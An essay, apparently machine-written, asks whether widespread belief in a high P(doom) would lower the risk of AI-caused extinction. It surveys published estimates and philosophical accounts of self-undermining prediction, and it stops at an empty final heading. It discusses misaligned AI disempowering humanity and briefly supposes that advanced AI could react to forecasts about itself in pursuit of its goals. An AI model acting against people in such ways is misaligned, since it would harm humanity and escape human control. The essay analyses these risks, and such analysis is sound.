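# Self-undermining predictions of AI doom: would widespread belief in a high risk lower the risk?

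## The puzzle and the terms it uses

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently without control over their own future. The probability a person assigns to such an outcome is usually called their P(doom), and the figures attributed to well-known people run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Humans build AI, and they might stop if they came to believe that it would very likely kill them. Unlike the forecast of an eclipse, a high P(doom) could therefore be a self-undermining prediction, meaning one that becomes less likely to come true when people believe it.

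Suppose a forecaster announces in 2027 that there is a 95% chance AI will cause human extinction by 2050. The forecaster has a good record and gives reasons, and within a year nearly everyone accepts the figure, including ministers, investors and staff at AI companies. Governments agree to halt work on more capable systems and enforce the halt. Humanity still exists in 2050. Was the forecast wrong?

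The forecast gave a 95% chance to something that did not happen, and by the time everyone believed it, the danger it described had largely gone. The forecaster would reply that the danger went because people believed the forecast, and that without the halt they would probably all be dead. Survival alone doesn't show whether the forecaster is right, because a 95% forecast leaves a 5% chance that the event does not happen.

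Published estimates of AI risk raise the same puzzle. A probability given without explanation does not show whether the forecaster allowed for people's reaction to the danger or assumed that they would carry on as before. Two people who agree entirely about the technology can therefore publish very different numbers.

### Credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in extinction from AI is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 95 red balls and 5 white ones. A credence belongs to one person at one time and is based on the evidence that person has then. It is not a frequency, since nobody has a record of how often any earlier civilisations survived building such AI.

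This leads to a common complaint, made by Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, that P(doom) figures sound scientific although no data support them. The complaint is correct about frequencies. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, replies in its *FAQ* that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. It calls the survey answers rough estimates.

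Even without data, probability theory constrains which credences are reasonable, because it limits how people can expect their own credences to change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to AI. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by probability. If p is today's credence and q is the probability of one day holding at least 2p, then q × 2p cannot exceed p, so q cannot exceed one half. Someone who is at 1% now and fully expects to be at 10% after seeing the next few generations of AI should already be well above 1%. Likewise, a forecaster who expects governments to step in and reduce the risk should lower their estimate before that happens.

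### The term P(doom)

The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of A. The earliest traceable use is a sarcastic 2010 comment on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. Tim Tyler wrote that anyone curious about "p(DOOM)" should not consult an organisation that collects donations for preventing it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a written discussion in late 2021. It is unclear whether Shah got it from Tyler or coined it independently. The term spread widely after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 Wikipedia had a list of named people's p(doom) estimates.

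People who use it often mean different things. They can differ about which event counts, when it has to happen by, and what they assume people will do about AI in the meantime.

Shendruk defines doom as human extinction only. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Wikipedia's wider phrase, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Carlsmith counts only existential catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones its makers wanted. This excludes a catastrophe caused by a person who uses an obedient AI to build a weapon. The definition can change the answer completely. Someone who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people could truthfully answer Shendruk's question with a figure near zero.

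Two of the most quoted estimates show how easily the probability of one event can be mistaken for the probability of another. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the original wording of both, and neither phrase mentions extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists both numbers directly after a survey figure for extinction risk, though it also warns that definitions of doom vary.

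Dates get lost in the same way. Shendruk quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and a few lines later restates this as more than 10% "by 2030". The restatement more than doubles the claim, because a 10% risk over four years would come to about 23% over ten if the danger were the same every year. Other people give a P(doom) for this century, or for any time at all.

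The policy that a speaker assumes is the hardest of these to recover, because speakers seldom state it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay by Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who calls a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". The last five words make this a statement about one course of events only. A plain P(doom) is supposed to cover every course, each weighted by its likelihood, and that puts tight limits on what a very high figure can mean. Take a forecaster who thinks that a halt would cut the risk to 10%. Even if extinction were certain without a halt, this forecaster could reach 95% overall only by putting the chance of a halt below 6%, since 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 1 is 0.946. A forecaster who says 95% has therefore either more or less written off a halt, or thinks that a halt would not help much, or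 has left the possibility out. (Some critics of the term would rather ask for a separate probability under each policy.)

Changing the wording of a survey question could help show how much the assumption matters. The closest thing to such a test is a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The poll's designers took a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, they answered in ranges while the researchers typed in a number, and there were more than two years of AI progress between the two polls. The added word may therefore explain some of the gap or none of it.

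### Current estimates

AI researchers gave new estimates of the risk in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, responded publicly with the estimate of over 10% that Shendruk quotes and added, according to Common Dreams, that the risk from present models is low. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Both figures are lower bounds, so either researcher's actual credence could be much higher. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for a decade, gave no number, but *Top AI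 pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The older list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* has the widest spread. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is at 99.9%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of the danger, is above 95%. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is above 80%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, is below 0.01%. These numbers are second-hand, from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI among others, and such lists sometimes disagree. This one puts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer of the field, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts him at 50%. The gap may not be a mistake, because people sometimes report the figure their own reasoning suggests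 and sometimes one they have adjusted towards the views of colleagues who disagree.

The standard reference for the views of AI researchers in general is still the survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them replied. One group gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" with no time limit. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. With a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, which is evidence against the common suspicion that the median can be explained by worried people being keener to take part. But it also means that for many respondents the 5% was close to a first impression.

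These answers are three years old, which is a long time in this field. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and nobody appears to have published a newer answer to the same question from a sample as large. The later large surveys measure something else. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* (Karanam) concludes that their answers suggest little concern about an existential threat. But an open question records what comes to mind first, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well write about misinformation or jobs. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% in its own survey. The UCL answers also date from the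 summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025), before companies had released the first models that reason at length before they answer.

In a more recent survey of AI researchers, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People could hold that policy preference whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. The newest group estimate of the probability itself comes from a small and unrepresentative sample. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, most of them leading figures in that field, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

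### Holding, announcing, believing and acting

The forecaster in the puzzle holds a credence of 95% and announces it, other people come to believe it, and governments act on it. Each of these steps can happen without the next.

People can keep their credence private or announce a different one. Coxon alleges that this is normal in the industry. In a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces, Coxon writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is the testimony of one former employee, and outsiders cannot easily check it. If it is true, the published figures from inside the companies understate the risk that people there see. A campaigner could also announce a credence higher than their own, since a frightening number may be useful to them.

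An announcement can also reach many people without persuading them. Coxon's thread had more than 24 million views within two days, but that figure does not measure how many people changed their minds. People who are persuaded may come to believe something other than what the speaker said, as would a reader who saw only the version of Hubinger's estimate that ends in 2030. Belief can also spread before the famous announcements. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, in which 53% already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. It is hard to convert that result into a credence, because "somewhat likely" may mean 60% to one respondent and 10% to another.

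Whatever those respondents meant, most of them did not behave like people who expect a catastrophe. SmarterArticles compares the 53% with another result from the same poll, that 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But people who fail to act don't always privately doubt the danger. Axios reports that leaders of AI companies who acknowledge the danger say they cannot slow down alone, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a similar reason why the country can't: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone who reasons like this can believe a very high estimate and still continue, and may even speed up in the hope that the most careful developer will reach advanced AI first.

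## What makes a prediction self-undermining

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck described a forecast that people made false by believing it. An agricultural economist expects a glut of wheat and predicts a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the prediction and turn so much land over to other uses that the glut never comes. The price may even rise a little.

The economist may have made no mistake, since the price would have fallen if the growers hadn't heard the prediction. Each grower also had a good reason to react, because planting something else avoids the loss whatever the neighbours do. But a company that stops building advanced AI cannot be sure of avoiding disaster, because its rivals may carry on.

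Philosophers disagree about whether a self-undermining prediction has to change the outcome or only its probability, and about whether anyone has to believe it. These disagreements hardly matter for the economist's wheat forecast, but they determine whether a P(doom) of 95% counts as self-undermining too.

### Prophecies that change what people do

The modern discussion starts with the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank is insolvent. The prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation", and people who believe it act in ways that make it true. In another of Merton's examples, two countries think war between them is inevitable, so each builds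 more weapons in response to the other's, and this eventually leads to war.

Merton discussed the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy". Such a prophecy fails because it changes what people would otherwise have done. Most later definitions rely on the same comparison between what people do after hearing a prediction and what they would have done without it.

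The philosopher of science Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for both self-fulfilling and self-undermining predictions. He defined it as "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event" (quoted in Lowe 2018, *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*). In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, and the attempts to escape the prophecy lead to the killing. Trying to prevent a predicted AI disaster can likewise help cause it, as might happen if a developer sped up to beat a less careful rival.

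Writers kept rediscovering the idea and renaming it. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, lists "bootstrapped induction" among the later labels, and Stenner (1963), in *Paradox, Prediction and Self-Vitiating Hypotheses*, wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem in the year of Buck's paper. Buck's own term was "reflexive prediction", and it was Buck who gave it an exact definition. As quoted by Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, it has four conditions, which come to this:

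1. The prediction would have had the opposite truth value if it had been private instead of public, or public instead of private.
2. Without that publicity or privacy, the people involved would not have held the beliefs that affected the outcome.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publication, or about the consequences, was abnormal or at least unexpected, either to the forecaster or to the people discussing the case.

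The wheat forecast meets all four conditions, provided that at least one person concerned did not foresee the growers' reaction. This last condition is odd because it makes the classification depend on what people happened to expect. If everyone concerned had foreseen the reaction, the forecast would no longer count as reflexive, although the price would move exactly as before. Another philosopher of science, Adolf Grünbaum, approved of the condition. His *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) called the distinction between normal and abnormal circumstances "perceptive and sound". The dependence on expectations is awkward for P(doom), because people already discuss openly whether a high estimate would lead to a halt.

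George Romanos offered a simpler definition in 1973. A prediction is reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style", meaning its wording and the channel that carries it, is a causal factor in whether it comes out true or false. When the style turns a true prediction into a false one, Romanos calls the prediction self-frustrating. Wording may well matter for P(doom), since "a 95% chance of extinction" and "a 5% chance of survival" could affect an audience differently even if the speaker means the same by both. (Mary Vetterling, who thought this the best definition available, nevertheless dropped the wording from it in 1976 and kept only the channel.)

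### From truth values to probabilities

Philosophers of science then largely left the subject alone until Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found two faults in Romanos's account. One was that Romanos treated a prediction as self-fulfilling when publishing it was sufficient to bring the event about. Publication can be sufficient for an event that would have happened anyway, in which case the prediction has not fulfilled itself. Kopec therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive if disseminating it is sufficient to make it true when it would otherwise have been false, or false when it would otherwise have been true.

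This repair does not fix the other fault. If chance affects the outcome even slightly, publishing a prediction cannot be sufficient to switch its truth value, and chance affects nearly everything social scientists try to predict. Kopec shows this with a hypothetical election.

Smith and Jones are running for president. Smith is nine votes ahead among voters who have made up their minds, and ten others will each decide by flipping a coin. Jones can win only if all ten vote for Jones. The probability of that is 1 in 1,024, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst has nevertheless concluded from unpublished polls that Jones will win. If the analyst announces this on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote will vote for Jones because Jones seems likely to win. Jones will then be nine votes ahead, Smith will need all ten undecided votes, and Jones's chance of winning will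 be above 99.9%.

The broadcast all but reverses the election, but the prediction still isn't strongly reflexive, because the coins could fall so that the same candidate wins with or without the broadcast. Kopec calls a prediction like this weakly reflexive, which means that disseminating it is enough to change the probability of the predicted event. The prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if the probability goes up and weakly self-frustrating if it goes down. Every strongly reflexive prediction is also weakly reflexive. Despite the word "weakly", the effect may be of any size, and in the election it is enormous.

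With the same numbers, publishing a prediction can have the opposite effect. Suppose the analyst announces that Smith will win, and the news prompts 18 people who would otherwise have stayed home to vote for Jones out of sympathy. Publication alone lowers the prediction's chance of being right from more than 99.9% to less than 0.1%.

Lowe objects that measuring changes in probability can miss large changes in behaviour. In 1981 experiments, Marwell and Ames asked people to contribute to a shared good. A strict economic hypothesis predicted that nobody would give anything. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of what they had, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Lowe imagines a version in which participants who are told of the prediction give 20% and the rest give 50%. Learning of the prediction has moved people a long way towards it, but a result of exactly zero is still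 about as improbable as before, so Kopec's measure would show almost no effect.

The objection is weaker against P(doom), because extinction either happens or does not, but it still has some force. Belief in a high estimate might delay a catastrophe by fifty years without making it any less likely in the end. A P(doom) with no time limit would then stay the same, even though the delay had allowed two more generations to live.

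### Theories and the people who believe them

Harel thinks all of these definitions put the emphasis in the wrong place, and that they should focus on whether somebody believes a prediction and reacts to that belief. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear next year. Editors find the prediction amusing and report on it without asking whether it is true, and the extra reports make the number wrong. The prediction has frustrated itself by Romanos's definition but not by Harel's, because the editors weren't reacting to a belief that it was true.

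Harel also considers the theory behind the prediction. A prediction about a single event cannot change from true to false, but a theory can yield true predictions before people believe it and false ones afterwards. A theory is self-defeating, relative to certain predictions and a certain group of agents, if it yielded a true prediction and later a false one about the same quantity, the agents believed the later prediction, that belief explains their reaction, and the reaction was enough to make the later prediction false. In the wheat case, the economist's unpublished predictions come true every year until the growers learn of the theory and believe it, and the next prediction then fails.

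Harel says the advantage of this is that scientists can check it. Anyone with the data can see whether last year's prediction was right, but nobody can observe what the price would have been if the growers had heard nothing.

Harel's asteroid case is much closer to AI risk. A physicist uses a theory with a good record to predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and correctly judges that no existing technology can stop it. The physicist publishes the prediction, and people everywhere believe it. One engineer refuses to give up and invents a device that prevents the collision. The case meets all four conditions: the theory had been right before, people believed the new prediction, their belief led to the invention, and the invention was enough to save the Earth.

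The prediction failed because it rested on the assumption that nothing would push the asteroid off its course. What the engineer did doesn't show that the laws of motion are wrong, so it seems strange to say that the theory defeated itself. A P(doom) that leaves out a possible halt can likewise be too high, even if the forecaster is entirely right about the technology.

Harel classifies reactions as weak, strong or vicious, though Kopec uses two of these words for something else. A weak reaction is a predictable one by people who are not trying to prove the forecaster wrong, such as the growers' switch to other crops. A strong reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, such as the engineer's. A reaction is vicious if its sole purpose is to make the prediction false.

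A government ban on training more capable AI would be a weak reaction in this sense, because forecasters can define a ban in advance and estimate how likely one would be. The sudden discovery of a reliable way to control advanced AI would be a strong reaction. Harel argues that a correct prediction is impossible when a strong reaction occurs, because nobody can define the reaction in advance. This argument is too pessimistic about probabilistic predictions. The physicist could not have described the engineer's device, but could have estimated a 10% chance that somebody would find a way to prevent the impact within 100 days, and published a 90% chance of impact instead of a certainty.

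For the vicious kind, Harel imagines wheat growers whose prices a ministry controls. They want to discredit the ministry's economist, so they grow less than the economist predicted and accept a loss for one season. A forecaster who has to publish first cannot predict correctly what people like this will do, because they will choose a different number from the one published. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that correct public predictions are often possible even though people react to them. They made an exception for this case but thought it unimportant in practice.

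People who halt AI development in order to survive differ from these growers, although they too want a prediction, "AI will kill everyone", to be false and act to make it false. They want to live, and would want that just as much if nobody had predicted anything. They would not try to refute a forecast that humanity will survive. The proof that nobody can forecast correctly against vicious agents relies on those agents opposing every prediction, so it does not apply to people who oppose only one outcome.

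### Comets, missiles and snow leopards

Merton thought that predictions affect events only in human affairs, and pointed out that forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not change its orbit. If that were right, a P(doom) might look out of place here, since much of it rests on claims about how machines will behave. Philosophers argued over the point for decades because it bore on whether social science differs in kind from physics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (Øfsti and Østerberg, 1982) describes how critics used self-defeating predictions as evidence that it does. According to the Wikipedia article *Reflexivity (social theory)*, Popper first took the Oedipus effect to be a mark of social science and later saw something equivalent in biology. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never managed to reconcile the effect with his view that all the sciences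 share one method.

Grünbaum had answered Merton in 1956 with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target and sends it this information as new instructions, so the missile changes course and hits. The prediction makes itself false without any human reaction. Buck replied that the case is not reflexive, because the missile obeys orders and does not act on beliefs. Grünbaum answered in 1963 that he had aimed the example at Merton's claim, not at Buck's definition. Buck concluded that they had been engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

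Harel resolves the disagreement by distinguishing what a prediction is about from who reacts to it. The asteroid prediction comes from physics, and there is a real example from zoology. Some decades ago, many scientists thought the snow leopard would probably soon die out. Governments and other organisations worked to protect it, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the list of endangered species. The prediction defeated itself only if this work is why the leopard survived, which Harel assumes. In any case, the example shows that officials and donors can make a prediction about leopards false. Halley's comet differs from the asteroid only because nobody has had both a reason and the means to push it.

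On this account, reflexivity requires agents, but they don't have to be human. Harel says humans are the only agents known so far. He grants, however, that advanced AI systems could in principle react to beliefs in order to reach their goals, and that philosophers dispute whether any already do. If some do, the audience for a published P(doom) includes the systems it is about.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree about wheat. They come apart in cases that are more like the debate about AI.

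One such case is a forecast that is widely known but rarely believed. Yudkowsky's estimate that P(doom) is above 95% has been public for years. Kopec compares a world where someone disseminates a prediction with one where nobody does, but this estimate was disseminated long ago. The question about P(doom) is what would change if people who have already heard the estimate came to believe it. Harel's account handles this case better because it allows a prediction to start having an effect when people change their minds, even if nobody publishes it again.

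Publishing an estimate can also have the opposite effect from believing it. A frightening estimate might attract investors who conclude only that AI must be very powerful, which would raise the risk without convincing anyone of it. If the same investors believed the estimate, they might withdraw their money. Belief can also change the risk without publication, as LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* points out. The head of an AI company who privately estimated the risk at 95% and closed the company would change the odds without announcing any figure.

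Suppose people believe a forecast of a 95% risk, and their response lowers the risk to 90%. Extinction is still by far the most likely outcome, so belief has not changed the truth value of "AI will kill everyone", and the prediction is not strongly reflexive. It does not satisfy Harel's conditions either, since a reaction that leaves a 90% risk is not enough to make the prediction false. (Harel allows in a footnote that the conditions could be rewritten in terms of probability.) The prediction is still weakly reflexive, and the effect is not trivial, because the chance of survival has doubled from 5% to 10%. A definition that excluded such effects would leave out most of what a warning could realistically achieve.

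In the last case, the audience would have acted anyway. Suppose governments are about to halt AI development because of a serious accident when the 95% forecast comes out. Ministers read it, believe it and order the halt, but they would have ordered the same halt on the same day without it. The forecast is not reflexive by Kopec's definition, because the risk is the same with it as without it. It may well be reflexive by Harel's, because the ministers believed the prediction, their belief can explain why they acted, and the halt was enough to prevent the catastrophe. Harel's definition leaves out the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Whether widespread belief in a high risk would lower the risk depends on that comparison, so the definition used here has to include it, even though nobody can observe the alternative.

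Harel's substitute for the comparison would not help much with extinction. The asteroid theory was credible because it had correctly predicted the asteroid's earlier positions. A theory of AI doom can only have been right about earlier years by predicting that humanity would survive them, which every rival theory also predicted.

### The definition that fits P(doom)

Weak reflexivity is the best starting point, but with belief in place of dissemination. A high P(doom) estimate is then self-undermining if doom would be less likely if people widely believed the estimate than it is with their actual beliefs. This definition keeps Kopec's comparison of probabilities and adds Harel's requirement that people react to what the forecast says.

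The definition was made for flat predictions such as "Jones will win". Kopec notes that "there is a 90% chance X will win the election" is strictly a statement about present chances, and leaves such forecasts for later work. Every P(doom) is a forecast of this kind, and belief in one can lower the chance of doom without making the estimate less accurate. Suppose the risk is 50% as things stand, and a forecaster mistakenly puts it at 20%. Everyone comes to believe the 20%, which is higher than most of them had thought, and they take precautions that lower the risk to 20%. The forecast is self-undermining by the definition, since doom has become less likely, even though belief in it has made the estimate accurate.

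Low estimates cause a different problem, because it is unclear which event they predict. Suppose nearly everyone accepts a P(doom) of 1%, AI companies relax their precautions, and the risk rises to 5%. The forecast has undermined itself if it predicted survival, but fulfilled itself if it predicted extinction, which is a strange way to describe a reassurance that made people careless. Either way, 1% is now too low. We can see this by comparing the estimate people believe with the risk that results from their believing it.

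## The argument step by step, and its likeness to the liar paradox

The puzzle of the 95% forecast comes from applying this comparison to an extreme case. According to the argument, if everyone believed a very high estimate, that estimate would be too high.

Nobody appears to have published the argument with its premises set out one by one. The closest explicit statement is a blog post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which includes advanced AI among its examples. It argues that predicting a high chance of disaster can make the disaster less likely, and that predicting a low chance can make it more likely. Its main example is climate change, where scientists predict severe harm, governments respond with policies to prevent it, and the worst predictions then probably don't come true.

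Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, had already argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Schubert calls this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster imagines everyone sleepwalking into disaster. Schubert also suggests that someone might flatly predict disaster, even though the prediction is likely to fail, because it may motivate people more than a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. Everyone knows that somebody will do something about a serious danger, so that kind of warning may have little effect.

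People have long made predictions to influence what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about King Louis XI of France, who planned to execute the court astrologer but first asked for a prediction of when the astrologer would die. The astrologer answered that it would be three days before the king's own death, and survived.

The version below is a reconstruction that takes claims from Schubert and the later post about how people react, and adds the assumption that everyone believes the estimate. Neither that assumption nor the comparison to the liar paradox appears in either source.

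### Five steps and a second turn

1. Everyone comes to believe that the risk of doom is very high, say 95%.
2. People who believe this try to prevent doom.
3. They are able to prevent it, or at least to make it much less likely.
4. Their efforts lower the risk well below 95%.
5. So an estimate of 95% is false if everyone believes it.

Universal belief is only a supposition here, made to see what would follow. Step 4 relies on the claims that people would try to prevent doom and would be able to. Since a 95% estimate leaves a 5% chance that doom won't happen, "false" here means that the estimate differs from the actual risk, which is the probability the evidence would support once it included people's reaction.

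The argument has a second turn, which starts when people see that their efforts have worked:

6. Everyone comes to believe a low estimate, say 5%.
7. People who believe this stop making sacrifices to prevent doom.
8. The risk rises well above 5%.
9. So an estimate of 5% is also false if everyone believes it.

Schubert grants in a single sentence that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves too. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect something similar from AI developers. They argue that if developers ever had powerful systems that were perfectly safe, researchers would take this as a reason to build still more powerful ones, which might not be safe. People could then become alarmed again, and the cycle could repeat.

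### The liar sentence and a doom with two values

The two turns resemble the liar paradox, which philosophers have discussed since antiquity. It concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then things are as it describes them, so it is false. If it is false, then things are again as it describes them, so it is true. The contradiction needs only two principles that seem harmless: every sentence is either true or false, and a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them.

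The doom argument comes close to the liar paradox if we remove the probabilities. Suppose people can believe only "doom" or "no doom", everyone always believes the same one, and their belief determines what happens.

| What everyone believes | What they do | What happens | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | Halt AI development | Humanity survives | No |
| No doom | Carry on | AI destroys humanity | No |

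Either belief would be false if everyone held it. People who think about their own situation will also alternate between the two. They believe "doom", realise that they will therefore halt, conclude "no doom", realise that they will therefore carry on, and believe "doom" again.

Yet the prediction of doom, unlike the liar sentence, involves no contradiction. The liar sentence is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. In the table, doom happens exactly when people do not believe in it, which is possible because a claim can be true even if nobody believes it.

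The sentence "Not everyone believes this sentence" is a closer match to the argument than the liar paradox. It would be false if everyone believed it, but it is true, without paradox, as long as even one person does not. A very high P(doom) could likewise be correct for as long as enough people reject it.

### Where the likeness ends

Suppose an astronaut has lost contact with Earth but can still watch it. The astronaut sees that everyone there believes "doom" and has halted AI development, and correctly concludes that there will be no doom. This belief can be true because nobody on Earth reacts to it. But being away from Earth would not help the astronaut decide whether the liar sentence is true.

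The liar sentence also contradicts itself at once, through its meaning alone, whereas a belief in doom can undermine itself only by changing what people do. Ministers have to read the forecast, negotiate a treaty and send inspectors to data centres, which takes years and can fail at any stage.

Because the reaction takes time, even the second turn is consistent. The danger might be high in 2027, low in 2032 after a halt, and high again in 2040 after people have relaxed. Three forecasters who each described the danger at one of those dates would all be right. A forecast for the whole period up to 2050 could allow for each change in advance.

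Real estimates also come in degrees. A reader who commented on the blog post denied that such cases are paradoxical, because even when no yes-or-no prediction would stay correct once people believed it, at least one numerical estimate usually would. The likeness to the liar paradox therefore makes the argument look more mysterious than it is. Whether a very high estimate would undermine itself depends on how people would behave and how much they could achieve.

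### Who believes a very high estimate

In 2026, belief in a risk near 95% is far from universal, even among people who are worried. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, close to the figures from Hinton and Amodei. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. That shows considerable concern, but a 10% estimate is far below 95%.

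Other forecasts are lower still. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast the damage that AI will do and put the chance that it kills around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Some people reject the whole idea. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

A forecaster may therefore say 95% because they expect most people not to believe it. They can tell an audience, without contradicting themselves, that the risk is 95% and that it would be much lower if the audience believed this.

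Some of the highest figures, perhaps including Yudkowsky's of above 95%, may not be the kind of estimate the argument is about. In a *Time* article quoted in the forum post *red teaming existential risk from ai*, Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will most likely die if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI in conditions at all like today's. That statement could still be true if everyone believed it and nobody built such an AI. Christiano's warning, quoted in Axios, likewise begins "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment".

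The argument also assumes more believers than a halt requires. The governments and companies that can build advanced AI or supply the chips for it would have to agree, but most of the world's population has no direct say. Even near-universal belief may not be enough, though, if one of the few exceptions is a well-equipped developer.

### From belief to action

People who believed the 95% might still not try to prevent doom. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, warns that a bleak forecast can lead people to give up, or to grab what they can while there is time. Their reaction could then help make the forecast come true. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks "doomerism may be counterproductive".

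Others may want to take part in whatever is coming. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Musk as having held back from AI before concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had also come to terms with the alternative: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone with this attitude could carry on even at a 95% risk. According to the same source, the attitude is probably not typical of people who run AI companies, and Musk's own position may have changed. In the week when Hubinger's estimate spread, Ronacher (2026) noted in *P(doom)* that Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all wanted to pace the development of advanced AI.

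A high P(doom) can also encourage development, because it implies that AI will become very powerful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress. It compares them to Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chip makers came to treat this as a timetable, since any company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Developers who expect both doom and powerful rivals could react the same way.

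Schubert is more hopeful and thinks people usually act when they have to. One of Schubert's examples is the Y2K problem, a fault in how computers stored dates, which programmers corrected before 2000. A commenter replied with disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War, which broke out after a crisis of more than a month. Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than forecasters expect. Hand-picked cases cannot settle the question, and another commenter suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions, though that would be hard.

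Schubert's list of the conditions under which people fail to act is more useful here. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to foresee, or seem less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, and the problem may be technically harder than people thought. If everyone believed the risk was 95%, it would no longer matter that the disaster was hard to foresee, and voters would probably care about it. But their belief would not give them more time or make AI easier to control, and it would not be enough to make rivals cooperate.

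### Whether a ban could hold in a race

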